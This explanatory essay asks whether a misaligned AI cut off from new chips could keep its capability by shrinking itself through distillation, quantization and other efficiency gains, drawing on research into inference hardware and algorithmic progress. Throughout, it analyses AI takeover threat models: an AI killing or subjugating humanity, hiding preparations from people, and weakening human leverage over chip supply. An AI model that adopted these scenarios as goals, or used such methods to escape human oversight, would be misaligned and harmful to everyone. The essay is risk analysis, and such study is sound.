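# Could efficiency gains let a misaligned AI run on fewer chips?

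## Why an AI would need replacement chips, and the reply from better software

Advanced AI systems run on specialised chips, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install by the thousand in data centres. The chips wear out, and making new ones relies on human workers at nearly every step. Some writers on AI risk find this somewhat reassuring. They argue that a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with human interests, could not kill everyone or defy everyone for long, because after some years it would run short of working hardware. Others reply that AI software keeps getting more efficient. If the same ability takes fewer chips each year, an AI with a shrinking supply might lose very little ability, at least for a while.

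Whether that answer works depends a good deal on what the chips are doing.

### What it takes to run a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus rules for combining them with an input. Developers set the numbers during training by repeatedly adjusting them against huge amounts of data. Inference means running the finished model, which takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Both training and inference use compute, the calculation that chips perform, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A training run occupies a big cluster of chips for weeks or months and then ends, while inference goes on for as long as the AI does anything. An AI cut off from new chips could therefore keep operating without further training, but it would still need chips for inference.

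Inference needs memory as well as arithmetic, because the chip must be able to reach the model's weights quickly. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) says that memory capacity determines the minimum hardware that can hold a model. Weights are commonly stored at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. At that precision, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, at 350 gigabytes and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 at 140. An H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes. Just to hold their weights, Llama 3 therefore needs two such chips and GPT-3 needs five, and a model with a trillion parameters would need 25.

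Then there is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read what it has stored. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a short text on a single chip with a model that uses all its weights for every token:

$$\text{time per token} = \max\left(\frac{p \cdot N}{B},\ \frac{2 \cdot N \cdot b}{C}\right)$$

Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the bandwidth, C the chip's arithmetic speed in FLOP per second, and b the number of requests the chip handles together. The left-hand term is the time to read the weights, the right-hand term is the time to do the arithmetic, and the longer of the two determines the speed. The small 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fills 16 gigabytes, and an H100 reads roughly 3 terabytes and performs roughly a thousand trillion operations a second. Reading the weights therefore takes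 about 5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one request takes 16 millionths of a second, so the arithmetic units are idle nearly all the time. But one reading of the weights can serve many requests, and the two times become equal at around 330 requests.

So the first running copy of an AI needs a lot of hardware, but the next few hundred add little to that. Each copy also needs memory for a cache of the text it is working on, which the formula leaves out. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, Patel and Singh calculate that this cache takes up 43 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, the length of a long book. GPT-3's older design would need 618 gigabytes at that length, more than its weights take up.

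An AI that loses half its chips will usually lose copies or speed well before it loses any skill. It loses skill only when the remaining chips can no longer hold the model, and even then it may be able to run the model slowly from storage. Ma and Patterson list a flash storage card that holds 4 terabytes but reads only 4 gigabytes a second. The larger Llama 3 would fit on one card, but would need about 35 seconds per token, or about twelve minutes for a short sentence.

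### The dependence argument

In *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger argues that humans could lose a conflict with a transformative AI (TAI) without the AI winning it, because the AI would depend on people for electricity and chips. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who in 2022 described a conflict with a powerful AI as being as deadly as everybody on Earth falling dead within the same second. In Heninger's account, the AI's electricity comes from a grid that people operate and repair. Its GPUs last about 5 to 7 years, though service records complicate that figure. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with only a few key firms at each step, scattered across the world. Much of the skill involved is unwritten, and engineers pass it on through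 apprenticeship.

The unwritten skill probably matters most, since an AI could presumably read any manual. *The Silicon Leash*, a later version of the same argument by the blogger dnhkng, compares two chipmakers, TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea. Both buy their most advanced lithography machines from ASML, the only company that makes them. Yet in 2025 more than 90% of TSMC's chips at the 3-nanometre generation reportedly worked, against about half of Samsung's. This suggests that unwritten skill matters, but Samsung had also moved to a newer transistor design, which may explain part of the gap, and chipmakers keep exact yields secret. The blogger concludes that a superintelligent AI would depend on human chipmaking for at least 10 to 20 years, though this estimate seems to be more a judgement than a calculation.

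In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee makes the same point with a thought experiment. If every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies may already have trained AI systems on the industry's unwritten knowledge, because automating the work is profitable. Alternatively, she says, the systems may be generally capable enough to do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error.

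Heninger anticipates something like the second answer. He grants that an AI might well work out how to run the whole supply chain, but it could not be confident of that without trying. Killing everyone first would make its future depend on untested skills. If it practised beforehand, people would have a much better chance of noticing, because a chip industry is harder to hide than an intention. It might instead persuade or enslave the people who have the skills, but it would need all the relevant people, across many countries, which looks harder than winning over a chosen few. The remaining objection is that the AI might not care about its own survival. Heninger replies that an AI with long-term goals would care, and that an AI without them has less reason to kill everyone.

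This is a decent argument against a sudden extinction scenario, but a much weaker one against a scenario in which an AI seizes power and keeps the chip engineers at work. One reader of the post on the forum LessWrong expected that a greedy AI's most efficient route to independence would involve keeping some humans around, possibly for generations. Another reader, on the AI Impacts blog, complained that Heninger overstates the AI's difficulties by missing obvious partial remedies. Running on less hardware could be one such remedy, but it is not among the objections Heninger answers, and *The Silicon Leash* does not discuss it either. The blogger writes of the 17 years ASML spent developing its machines, "You don't skip that timeline with a clever algorithm." That may be true, but a clever algorithm might reduce the number of chips an AI needs in the meantime.

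### The reply, and the limit that comes with it

Cotra (2026) comes close to stating this reply in *Self-sufficient AI*, an essay mainly about a milestone to replace the vague term "artificial general intelligence". The milestone is a self-sufficient AI population, which is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots behind them, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra writes that such AIs might at first multiply just by distilling themselves into smaller models, or by making their code more efficient in other ways, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. But they would "eventually mine out pure software improvements", and after that they could grow only by building more hardware.

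Cotra is discussing growth there, but if ten copies can run where one ran before, the original number of copies can also run on about a tenth of the chips. This is the reply to the dependence argument, though Cotra goes on to say that it has a limit. She does not estimate how large the software gains would be or how soon they would run out. In a footnote, she says she expects such a population to train much more capable successors quickly, but leaves this aside to keep her definition minimal. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, she describes better software as only one of the feedback loops that AIs would have to close. Chips come out of factories full of machines, which other machines built, and so on down to raw materials.

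Distillation, the method she names, means training a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses an image classifier to explain why imitation works so well. Given a picture of a dog, the teacher might assign a probability of 0.9 to dog, 0.06 to wolf, 0.02 to fox and 0.0001 to cat. A student that learns to reproduce all of these numbers also picks up the similarities between animals that the teacher has learned. Quantization is a cruder method that stores each weight in fewer bits. At four bits per weight, GPT-3 would take up about 88 gigabytes instead of 350.

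For the reply to succeed, four things have to be true:

1. Large software gains are still available.
2. The gains apply to running a model, and not only to training one.
3. The AI can obtain them without new chips.
4. They outpace chip attrition, the loss of working chips through failure and wear, for long enough.

Most of the published evidence on AI efficiency concerns the first premise. Researchers have tracked how much training compute a given level of performance takes from year to year, and they have run controlled experiments that retrain models with and without particular inventions. This work measures past gains. Judging how much improvement is left requires theoretical estimates of the hardware floor, the least hardware on which a given level of ability could run with any software. If current models are already near that floor, better software won't help the AI much, however large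 the past gains were.

The second premise does not follow from the first, as one of the most successful recent designs shows. A mixture-of-experts model has many blocks of weights and uses only a few of them for each token. This lets developers build much larger and better models for a modest increase in training cost, but Ma and Patterson point out that it makes inference harder, because all the blocks must stay in memory. Mixtral, an example in Patel and Singh's survey, uses 12.9 billion parameters per token but has to store 46.7 billion. An AI short of chips may therefore be worse off with this design. Experiments that shrink finished models test the second premise directly. Market prices for a fixed level of performance are a less clean test, because they can also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers cut their margins.

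The third premise concerns how much compute it takes to find and apply the gains. Some methods need very little. According to Patel and Singh, one quantization method can compress a 175-billion-parameter model in a few GPU-hours. Distillation takes more because the student model has to be trained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that distillation also requires an existing teacher model, so it cannot directly push the best models further. An AI that only wants a smaller version of itself can act as the teacher. Discovering new methods usually requires experiments on chips that the AI could otherwise use for other work. Studies of AI-led research are relevant to how much an AI could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

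Hardware service records supply the other half of the fourth premise. If a fraction s of the original chips still works, and software has cut the hardware needed by a factor g, the AI can keep up its original activity as long as s × g is at least 1. With a tenth of its chips left, it needs a tenfold gain. It needs less if it began with spare chips, and more if it must also set chips aside for research. The gains last "long enough" if they continue until the AI can make chips without human help, and forecasts of that date differ by decades. Cotra's limit defeats the reply only if the software gains run out before then.

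### Three meanings of "keeping its capability"

How large g has to be depends on what the AI is trying to keep. The least demanding aim is to keep one copy running with the same skill as before. A model the size of the larger Llama 3 would need two H100s, and even a trillion-parameter model would need only a few dozen, while a single data centre has thousands. Electricity would also be less of a problem, because solar panels and batteries could power a few chips without a grid. Better software would help, but attrition would have to be extremely severe before the AI needed it. However, a surviving copy might not be able to do very much. Without robots or a workforce, even a very able copy would be far from able to run a chip factory.

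Keeping the same number of copies running is far harder. A large AI population is powerful partly because of how much work it does in parallel, which falls roughly in proportion to the number of working chips unless better software compensates. The inequality describes this case, the one in which all four premises must hold fully.

The AI might instead need to keep the same power relative to humans, in which case a constant number of copies could be too many or too few. If people still hold the chip factories and refuse to sell, they can add new hardware every year and may well discover the same software improvements, so an AI that only maintains its number of copies falls behind. If the AI has wrecked or captured the factories, it might be able to run far fewer copies and still remain more powerful than humans. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep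 firm control of it while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. People would then retain some replacement leverage, the bargaining or blocking power that comes from being the only suppliers of new chips, but it is unclear whether they could use it. Efficiency figures and service records are of little help in answering that question. The evidence is mostly scenarios, which depend on assumptions about who controls the factories and how well people can coordinate a refusal.

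## Historical estimates and experiments on training efficiency

Researchers largely agree that AI software has become far more efficient since 2012, but they disagree about how large the gain was and what produced it. For an AI that is losing chips, the source of the gain may matter more than its size, because some gains are only available to developers who keep adding compute.

### How researchers measure a training efficiency gain

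If an old method needs 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP of training to reach some level of performance and a new method needs 10²⁰, the new method has a training efficiency gain of 3. Researchers usually measure performance by loss, a score for how badly a model predicts each next token in text it has not seen. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Loss falls quite smoothly as models and datasets grow, so a formula called a scaling law can describe it.

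Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from this scaling law:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, while A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate from data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since text is never fully predictable. To bring in progress over time, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow with the publication year Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

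$$N_{\text{eff}} = N \cdot e^{r_N (Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D \cdot e^{r_D (Y - Y_0)}$$

A later model therefore counts as having more parameters and data than it really has. Fitting the formula to many published models gives the growth rates r_N and r_D. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so the compute needed to reach a fixed loss falls at the rate r_N + r_D.

As an invented example, suppose a model with 1 billion parameters is trained on 20 billion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If a year of progress makes each parameter as useful as 1.5 old ones and each token as useful as two, a model with 667 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens reaches the same loss with 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training compute has fallen to a third in a year, so it halves about every seven and a half months. But the new model still needs two-thirds of the old one's memory, so despite the threefold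 gain in training efficiency, an AI that only has to keep running needs only about a third less hardware.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, a standard set of news text. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose among them largely by how well each predicted results for models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. These figures cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not later stages such as reinforcement learning.

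If the compute needed to reach a given performance halved at about that rate from 2014 to 2023, training efficiency rose around 22,000-fold. Later papers usually give the period for this figure as 2012–2023. Physical training compute grew about a millionfold from 2014 to 2023, and by the paper's estimate, that growth accounts for 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance.

Ho and colleagues called the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation, and no comparison in their dataset shows a gain of even 10,000. They also warned that some innovations may do little for small models, and said they had no compelling evidence that modern methods could make extremely small models match much larger ones. Such a match is very close to what the reply to the dependence argument requires.

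The paper also tries to separate better use of parameters from better use of data. Between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, it attributes about 0.8% of the improvement to parameter efficiency and 6.4% to data efficiency, with larger models and datasets accounting for the rest. If that split is right, most of the historical software gain reduced the compute needed for training without making models much smaller. However, in a 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lead author Anson Ho calls the split weak evidence because its confidence intervals are very wide and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reverse it.

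### Retraining old and new designs side by side

A statistical fit cannot show which inventions produced a gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify them by experiment. They began with ablations, in which a researcher removes or replaces one component of a design, retrains the model, and measures how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. They tested the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the way the model encodes word order, and several other parts of the standard recipe. Most of these reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

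The baseline for the comparison was the LSTM, the leading design for language models before the transformer arrived in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a transformer can look back directly at every earlier token. In small training runs, all the tested changes together, including the move to transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

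Gundlach and colleagues then searched the literature for estimates of efficiency gains from changes they had not tested. They found gains of about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, at most 3-fold for better data and 1.7-fold for better tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Multiplied together with the gains they had tested, these come to about 76-fold, almost 300 times smaller than the 22,000.

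To see whether scale could fill the gap, they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to a little under 30 million. For each design they fitted a curve relating loss to training compute C:

$$L - 1.9 = A \cdot C^{-\alpha}$$

Here 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for a modern transformer, 0.089 for a transformer with the older components put back, and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformer exponents are nearly equal, so the newer components improve efficiency by about the same factor at any scale. The LSTM's loss falls more slowly as compute increases. To match the transformer's loss, the LSTM's compute must grow as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute thus requires a roughly 24-fold increase for the LSTM, which widens the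 transformer's advantage by a factor of 2.4. In the experiments themselves, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one.

Another scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake in how developers divided compute between model size and training data. Researchers at OpenAI recommended in 2020 spending most of any extra compute on larger models. A DeepMind team showed in 2022, with a model called Chinchilla, that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. The error reduced efficiency only slightly in small runs, but the loss grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this from published scaling laws, without running new experiments.

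For a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, extrapolation gives a 352-fold efficiency gain from the move from LSTMs to early transformers, a 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla correction, and a gain of about 2.6-fold from everything that does not depend on scale. These gains multiply to a total of 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain is only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

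The total efficiency gain is much less certain than its dependence on scale. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 gives a total of 6,930, and a later revision halved it. When they vary the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. Anson Ho objects that the LSTM runs stop below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the paper extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. The LSTMs may also be at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning to tune transformers at scale but not LSTMs. Still, Gundlach and colleagues measured the widening gap at small scale directly, and it fits an earlier finding in speech modelling that transformers improve faster with compute than LSTMs do. Errors are therefore unlikely to explain all of the dependence on scale.

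### Missing inventions and better data

The figure for mixture-of-experts models is the easiest to challenge, because Gundlach and colleagues took it from the literature. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 article from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two studies with much larger gains. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰. The estimates differ in size, but in both studies the gain keeps growing with compute. If they are right, both the total of 3,360 and the share that depends on scale are too low. That would be bad for an AI short of chips, because mixture-of-experts models need a lot of memory.

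Other critics think the experiments covered too few inventions. In the post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have contributed less than a factor of 10 since 2018. One commenter on the post replied that the field had produced more than 40 innovations while Gundlach's team had tested six, and that a single newer optimizer, Muon, was worth about a factor of two. A member of the team answered that Muon and several of the other innovations the commenter listed fell outside the period the paper set out to explain, which ended in mid-2023. Byrnes first put the figure at 3 to 5 and raised it to 10 in response to the comments.

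He also treats the engineering work of fitting software to particular chips separately. This work can give large savings over a careless first version, but he argues the savings are limited, because a chip cannot be more than 100% busy and a weight cannot use less than one bit. Such savings do not show up in a count of FLOP, though they would matter to an AI trying to get the most out of old hardware.

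As a check on his figures, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open-source model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches the benchmark score of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from engineering. He is guessing at the split, but not at the total or the hardware price trend, which together imply a software gain of about 100-fold in seven years, or slightly less than a doubling each year.

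A controlled experiment gives almost the same rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of one public training recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold in six years, again a little under a doubling each year. At the rate Ho and colleagues found, the gain would have been several hundredfold.

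Better data improved training efficiency by a factor of 12 in this experiment, but by a factor of at most 3 in the literature that Gundlach and colleagues surveyed. Different measures of performance probably explain some of the gap. Training on carefully chosen educational text helps a model answer test questions much more than it helps it predict an arbitrary page of Wikipedia, so a study that measures performance by loss will miss most of the benefit.

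Data quality is another reason to doubt that small training runs get only small gains. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste, while large models can train on a lot of mediocre text without harm. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering becomes less useful as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. An AI that trained small models on a small budget might therefore gain more from good data than the leading companies do now, and less from new designs.

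Published estimates of gains in training efficiency are very rough. Those that Anson Ho reviewed for Epoch AI range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Parker Whitfill has argued that progress could be up to nine times slower than Ho and colleagues estimated, because their method treats every laboratory in a given year as equally good at software. Some estimates also include models trained on a larger model's output but count only the compute spent on the smaller one. Ho's best guess, which includes the later stages of training, is still about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. He points out that models improved considerably over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by gains that depend on scale.

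### What an AI with few chips could expect

During the years that these studies cover, developers found new methods and increased their compute at the same time. An AI cut off from new chips could only find new methods. Forethought separated the two effects using an earlier version of Gundlach's results. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold if compute grew as it did historically, but only 155-fold if compute stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing the LSTM, which an AI built on transformers cannot do again.

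These numbers may exaggerate how much a fixed supply of compute would limit efficiency gains, because they compare designs many years apart. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that AI companies probably compare their new methods with last year's, and compute has grown only a few-fold in that time. In his hypothetical example, a company measures a gain of about 3x in a year, but only 2.5x when it tests both sets of methods at the earlier compute budget. If that is typical, most of the recent annual gains would also be available with constant compute. However, Davidson is guessing how companies calculate their gains, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question. An AI whose chips are failing would also be in a harder position than one with constant compute, which is the case he considers.

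At the speed given earlier, one H100 can perform 10¹⁶ FLOP in ten seconds. A dozen H100s at 40% utilization, which is typical of large training runs, could match the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in about a month, and a thousand could reach 10²⁴ in the same time. An AI with a thousand working chips could therefore train far above the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of only 20, though about a hundred times below the 10²⁶ FLOP that Forethought gives for today's largest runs. If a new design's advantage over the transformer grew with scale as steeply as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, its gain would be about six times smaller at 10²⁴ FLOP than at 10²⁶. That would be a serious handicap, but it would not make new training pointless.

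An existing model's weights retain what the original training run put into them, even if the cluster that produced them breaks down. Scale dependence therefore mainly threatens an AI's growth, by making better successors harder to train. It has much less effect on whether the present model can survive.

The present model must be made smaller to run on fewer chips, and more efficient training helps with that only indirectly. A developer can train a smaller model on more data until it reaches the same loss. The scaling law, with the constants from the DeepMind study that Gundlach and colleagues also use, implies that a model one-eighth the size of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens can match its loss with about 14 times as much data and 1.8 times as much compute. At one-sixteenth the size, it needs more than 300 times the data and 20 times the compute. Below about one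 twenty-fourth the size, no amount of data is enough, at least with the same methods.

An AI short of chips could use extra compute once to train a smaller model for longer, then save compute on every token, but developers may already have made much of this saving. Patel and Han write that developers train their leading models up to 100 times past the point that would make the best use of training compute, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

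Some gains in training efficiency increase the compute needed to run a model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which produce long chains of intermediate text before they answer, was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. These models also need much more compute to run, so an AI that is already capable but has few chips would be gaining skill by using more of the compute it lacks. Falling prices for a fixed level of performance suggest that running costs have dropped too, but Byrnes attributes most of that drop to distillation, which is a separate way to get a smaller model.

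### The faster fall in loss since early 2026

Almost all of this evidence dates from 2025 or earlier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives more recent figures. It reports the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company had kept out of training. It also proposes that developers use loss as a common measure when they agree on safety limits.

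Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the loss over time, using the data to choose where one ended and the other began. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

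A lower loss can come from better algorithms, better data or more compute, and the curve alone does not show how much each contributed. With Gundlach's exponent for the modern transformer, ten times the compute removes only about a fifth of the reducible loss, which is the part above the lowest loss any model could reach. To convert a fall of 0.156 into a multiple of compute, we would need to know how much of OpenAI's loss is reducible and how much compute each model used.

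The contrast is partly due to slow progress in the earlier period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and then drops sharply. Between those two models, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from the later stages of training and from reasoning models. A pseudonymous LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that combines software and compute. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, solved the problem in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research in a single model, and then made several larger models with computing capacity it had not been using. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation until there is a better one.

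If that is right, the underlying rate of software progress need not have risen sevenfold, or at all. Mowshowitz, however, quotes a METR staff member who thinks that gains in compute efficiency, more than added compute, appear to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Some of the break may also be an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer partway through, which can shift the scores, and it acknowledges that the set of test code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this worry about the shape of the curve, though Mowshowitz doubts that it explains the result.

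Software and compute probably both contributed, in proportions that are still unknown. Data from more companies would help. Kaplan (2026) has since published a loss curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, stresses that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so both curves miss any efficiency gains in that stage.

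The drop in OpenAI's loss is relevant to the dependence argument because it is evidence against the view that pretraining had run out of improvements by 2025. But it doesn't show how many chips the new models need, because OpenAI could have lowered the loss by building a larger model.

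## Experiments on making a trained model smaller

Researchers study how few chips a trained model can run on by shrinking it and testing what it can still do. Besides quantization and distillation, they use pruning, which deletes some of the model's weights.

### One model at four sizes

The possible savings in memory are very large. This table counts only the weights and assumes chips with 80 gigabytes each, like the H100.

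| Model | Bits per weight | Memory for weights | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 16 | 2,000 GB | 25 chips |
| 1 trillion parameters | 4 | 500 GB | 7 chips |
| 30-billion-parameter student | 16 | 60 GB | 1 chip |
| 30-billion-parameter student | 4 | 15 GB | 1 consumer graphics card |

The largest version needs 133 times as much memory as the smallest. If the smallest were just as capable, chip attrition would hardly threaten the AI. The experiments suggest that going from 16 bits to 4 usually reduces capability only a little, while going from a trillion parameters to 30 billion reduces it a good deal more.

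Real files are somewhat larger than the table implies because a quantized model must also store scaling factors. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4-bit weights made its coding models about 3.4 times smaller, rather than the 4 times that simple division would give. Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, takes up about 595 gigabytes at four bits, according to *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026). At that size, it would need eight of these chips.

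The table also leaves out the cache for the text that a model is working on, which for the larger Llama 3 took 43 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens. If the 30-billion-parameter student needed half as much, one long text would take 21 gigabytes, more than the student's weights, and the two would no longer fit together on a consumer card with 24 gigabytes. The seven chips in the second row would have 60 gigabytes to spare, enough for one cache the size of Llama's. Extra copies therefore need little extra memory only while their texts are short. On eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, Lee and colleagues found room for about 1.06 million tokens of cache beside Kimi-K2.5, or roughly eight texts of 128,000 tokens. Compressing the weights further made room for 1.43 million tokens, or about eleven texts.

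Developers can shrink the cache as well. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a design whose cache, at a million tokens, is a tenth the size of its predecessor's, but the company had to train new models to get it. Quantizing the cache of an existing model takes far less compute. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), a 4-bit cache lowered the scores of models with 14 and 32 billion parameters by less than one percentage point, even on maths problems with answers over 10,000 tokens long. At three bits, the loss exceeded 1.5 points for these models and 5 points for smaller ones. *Kitty* (2025) reports an average loss of about 13 points at two bits on long competition-maths answers, which a better method reduced to 3 or 4. The cache can therefore shrink about fourfold with little loss of accuracy. This matters most for small models, whose cache can take up most of the memory (*Not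 All Bits Are Equal*, 2025).

### Quantization

To quantize a model, a program divides the weights into small blocks and rounds each weight to one of a few evenly spaced values. A simple version for four bits is:

$$s = \frac{\max |w|}{7}, \qquad q = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad \hat{w} = s \cdot q$$

Here w is an original weight, s is the spacing between allowed values in its block, q is the stored whole number from −7 to 7, and ŵ is the weight the model then uses. If the largest weight in a block is 0.70, the spacing is 0.1, so a weight of 0.33 is stored as 3 and later read as 0.30. One outlier can make the other weights in a block much less accurate. If the largest weight were 7.0, the spacing would be 1 and the 0.33 would become zero. With smaller blocks, an outlier affects fewer weights, but every block needs its own s. With 32 weights to a block and 16 bits for s,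 each weight takes up 4.5 bits, including its share of s.

Developers can round a model's weights after training, or they can build the rounding into training, which is called quantization-aware training. The model then computes with rounded weights while the training program adjusts a precise copy of them. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which gives the program no direction to adjust in, so it calculates its adjustments as if the rounding step were absent. The model gradually settles on weights that still work well after rounding. The finished model needs less memory, but training takes no less compute because the arithmetic still runs at high precision.

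The standard early study of the trade-off is by Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*. They trained 465 small models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits, and then also quantized them after training. The loss that this later quantization added followed a simple formula:

$$\delta = C \cdot \frac{D^{\gamma_D}}{N^{\gamma_N}} \cdot e^{-P/\gamma}$$

P is the number of bits per weight after quantization, N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. The damage grows exponentially as bits are removed. It also grows with the amount of training data and shrinks with model size. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more data packs more information into each weight, so rounding destroys more. Past a certain point, further training makes the quantized model worse.

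This finding affects one saving from the previous section, training a smaller model on much more data. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 saw about 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the ratio that makes the best use of training compute. By the formula, such models should degrade the most when quantized. However, the study included no models above 1.7 billion parameters, and Kumar and colleagues emphasize the trends more than the fitted values.

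When they quantized weights during training, a model with N parameters behaved like a more precise model with fewer:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\left(1 - e^{-P/\gamma_w}\right)$$

If the constant γ_w is 3, a 4-bit model has 74% as many effective parameters as actual ones, and a 2-bit model has 49%. Going from 4 bits to 2 therefore halves the memory but removes only a third of the effective parameters, so if memory were the only constraint, many low-precision weights would be better than fewer high-precision ones. Kumar and colleagues tested this only down to 3 bits. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) has since fitted a similar law to models of 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters trained at very low precision. To exploit this, an AI would have to train a new model, and the extra parameters would require more arithmetic every time that model ran.

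Recent work has taken 4-bit training to much larger scales, using four bits for most of the arithmetic as well as for storage. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens had nearly the same loss as an 8-bit version and matched it on practical tests. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compared several recipes on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters and found that some layers must stay at higher precision.

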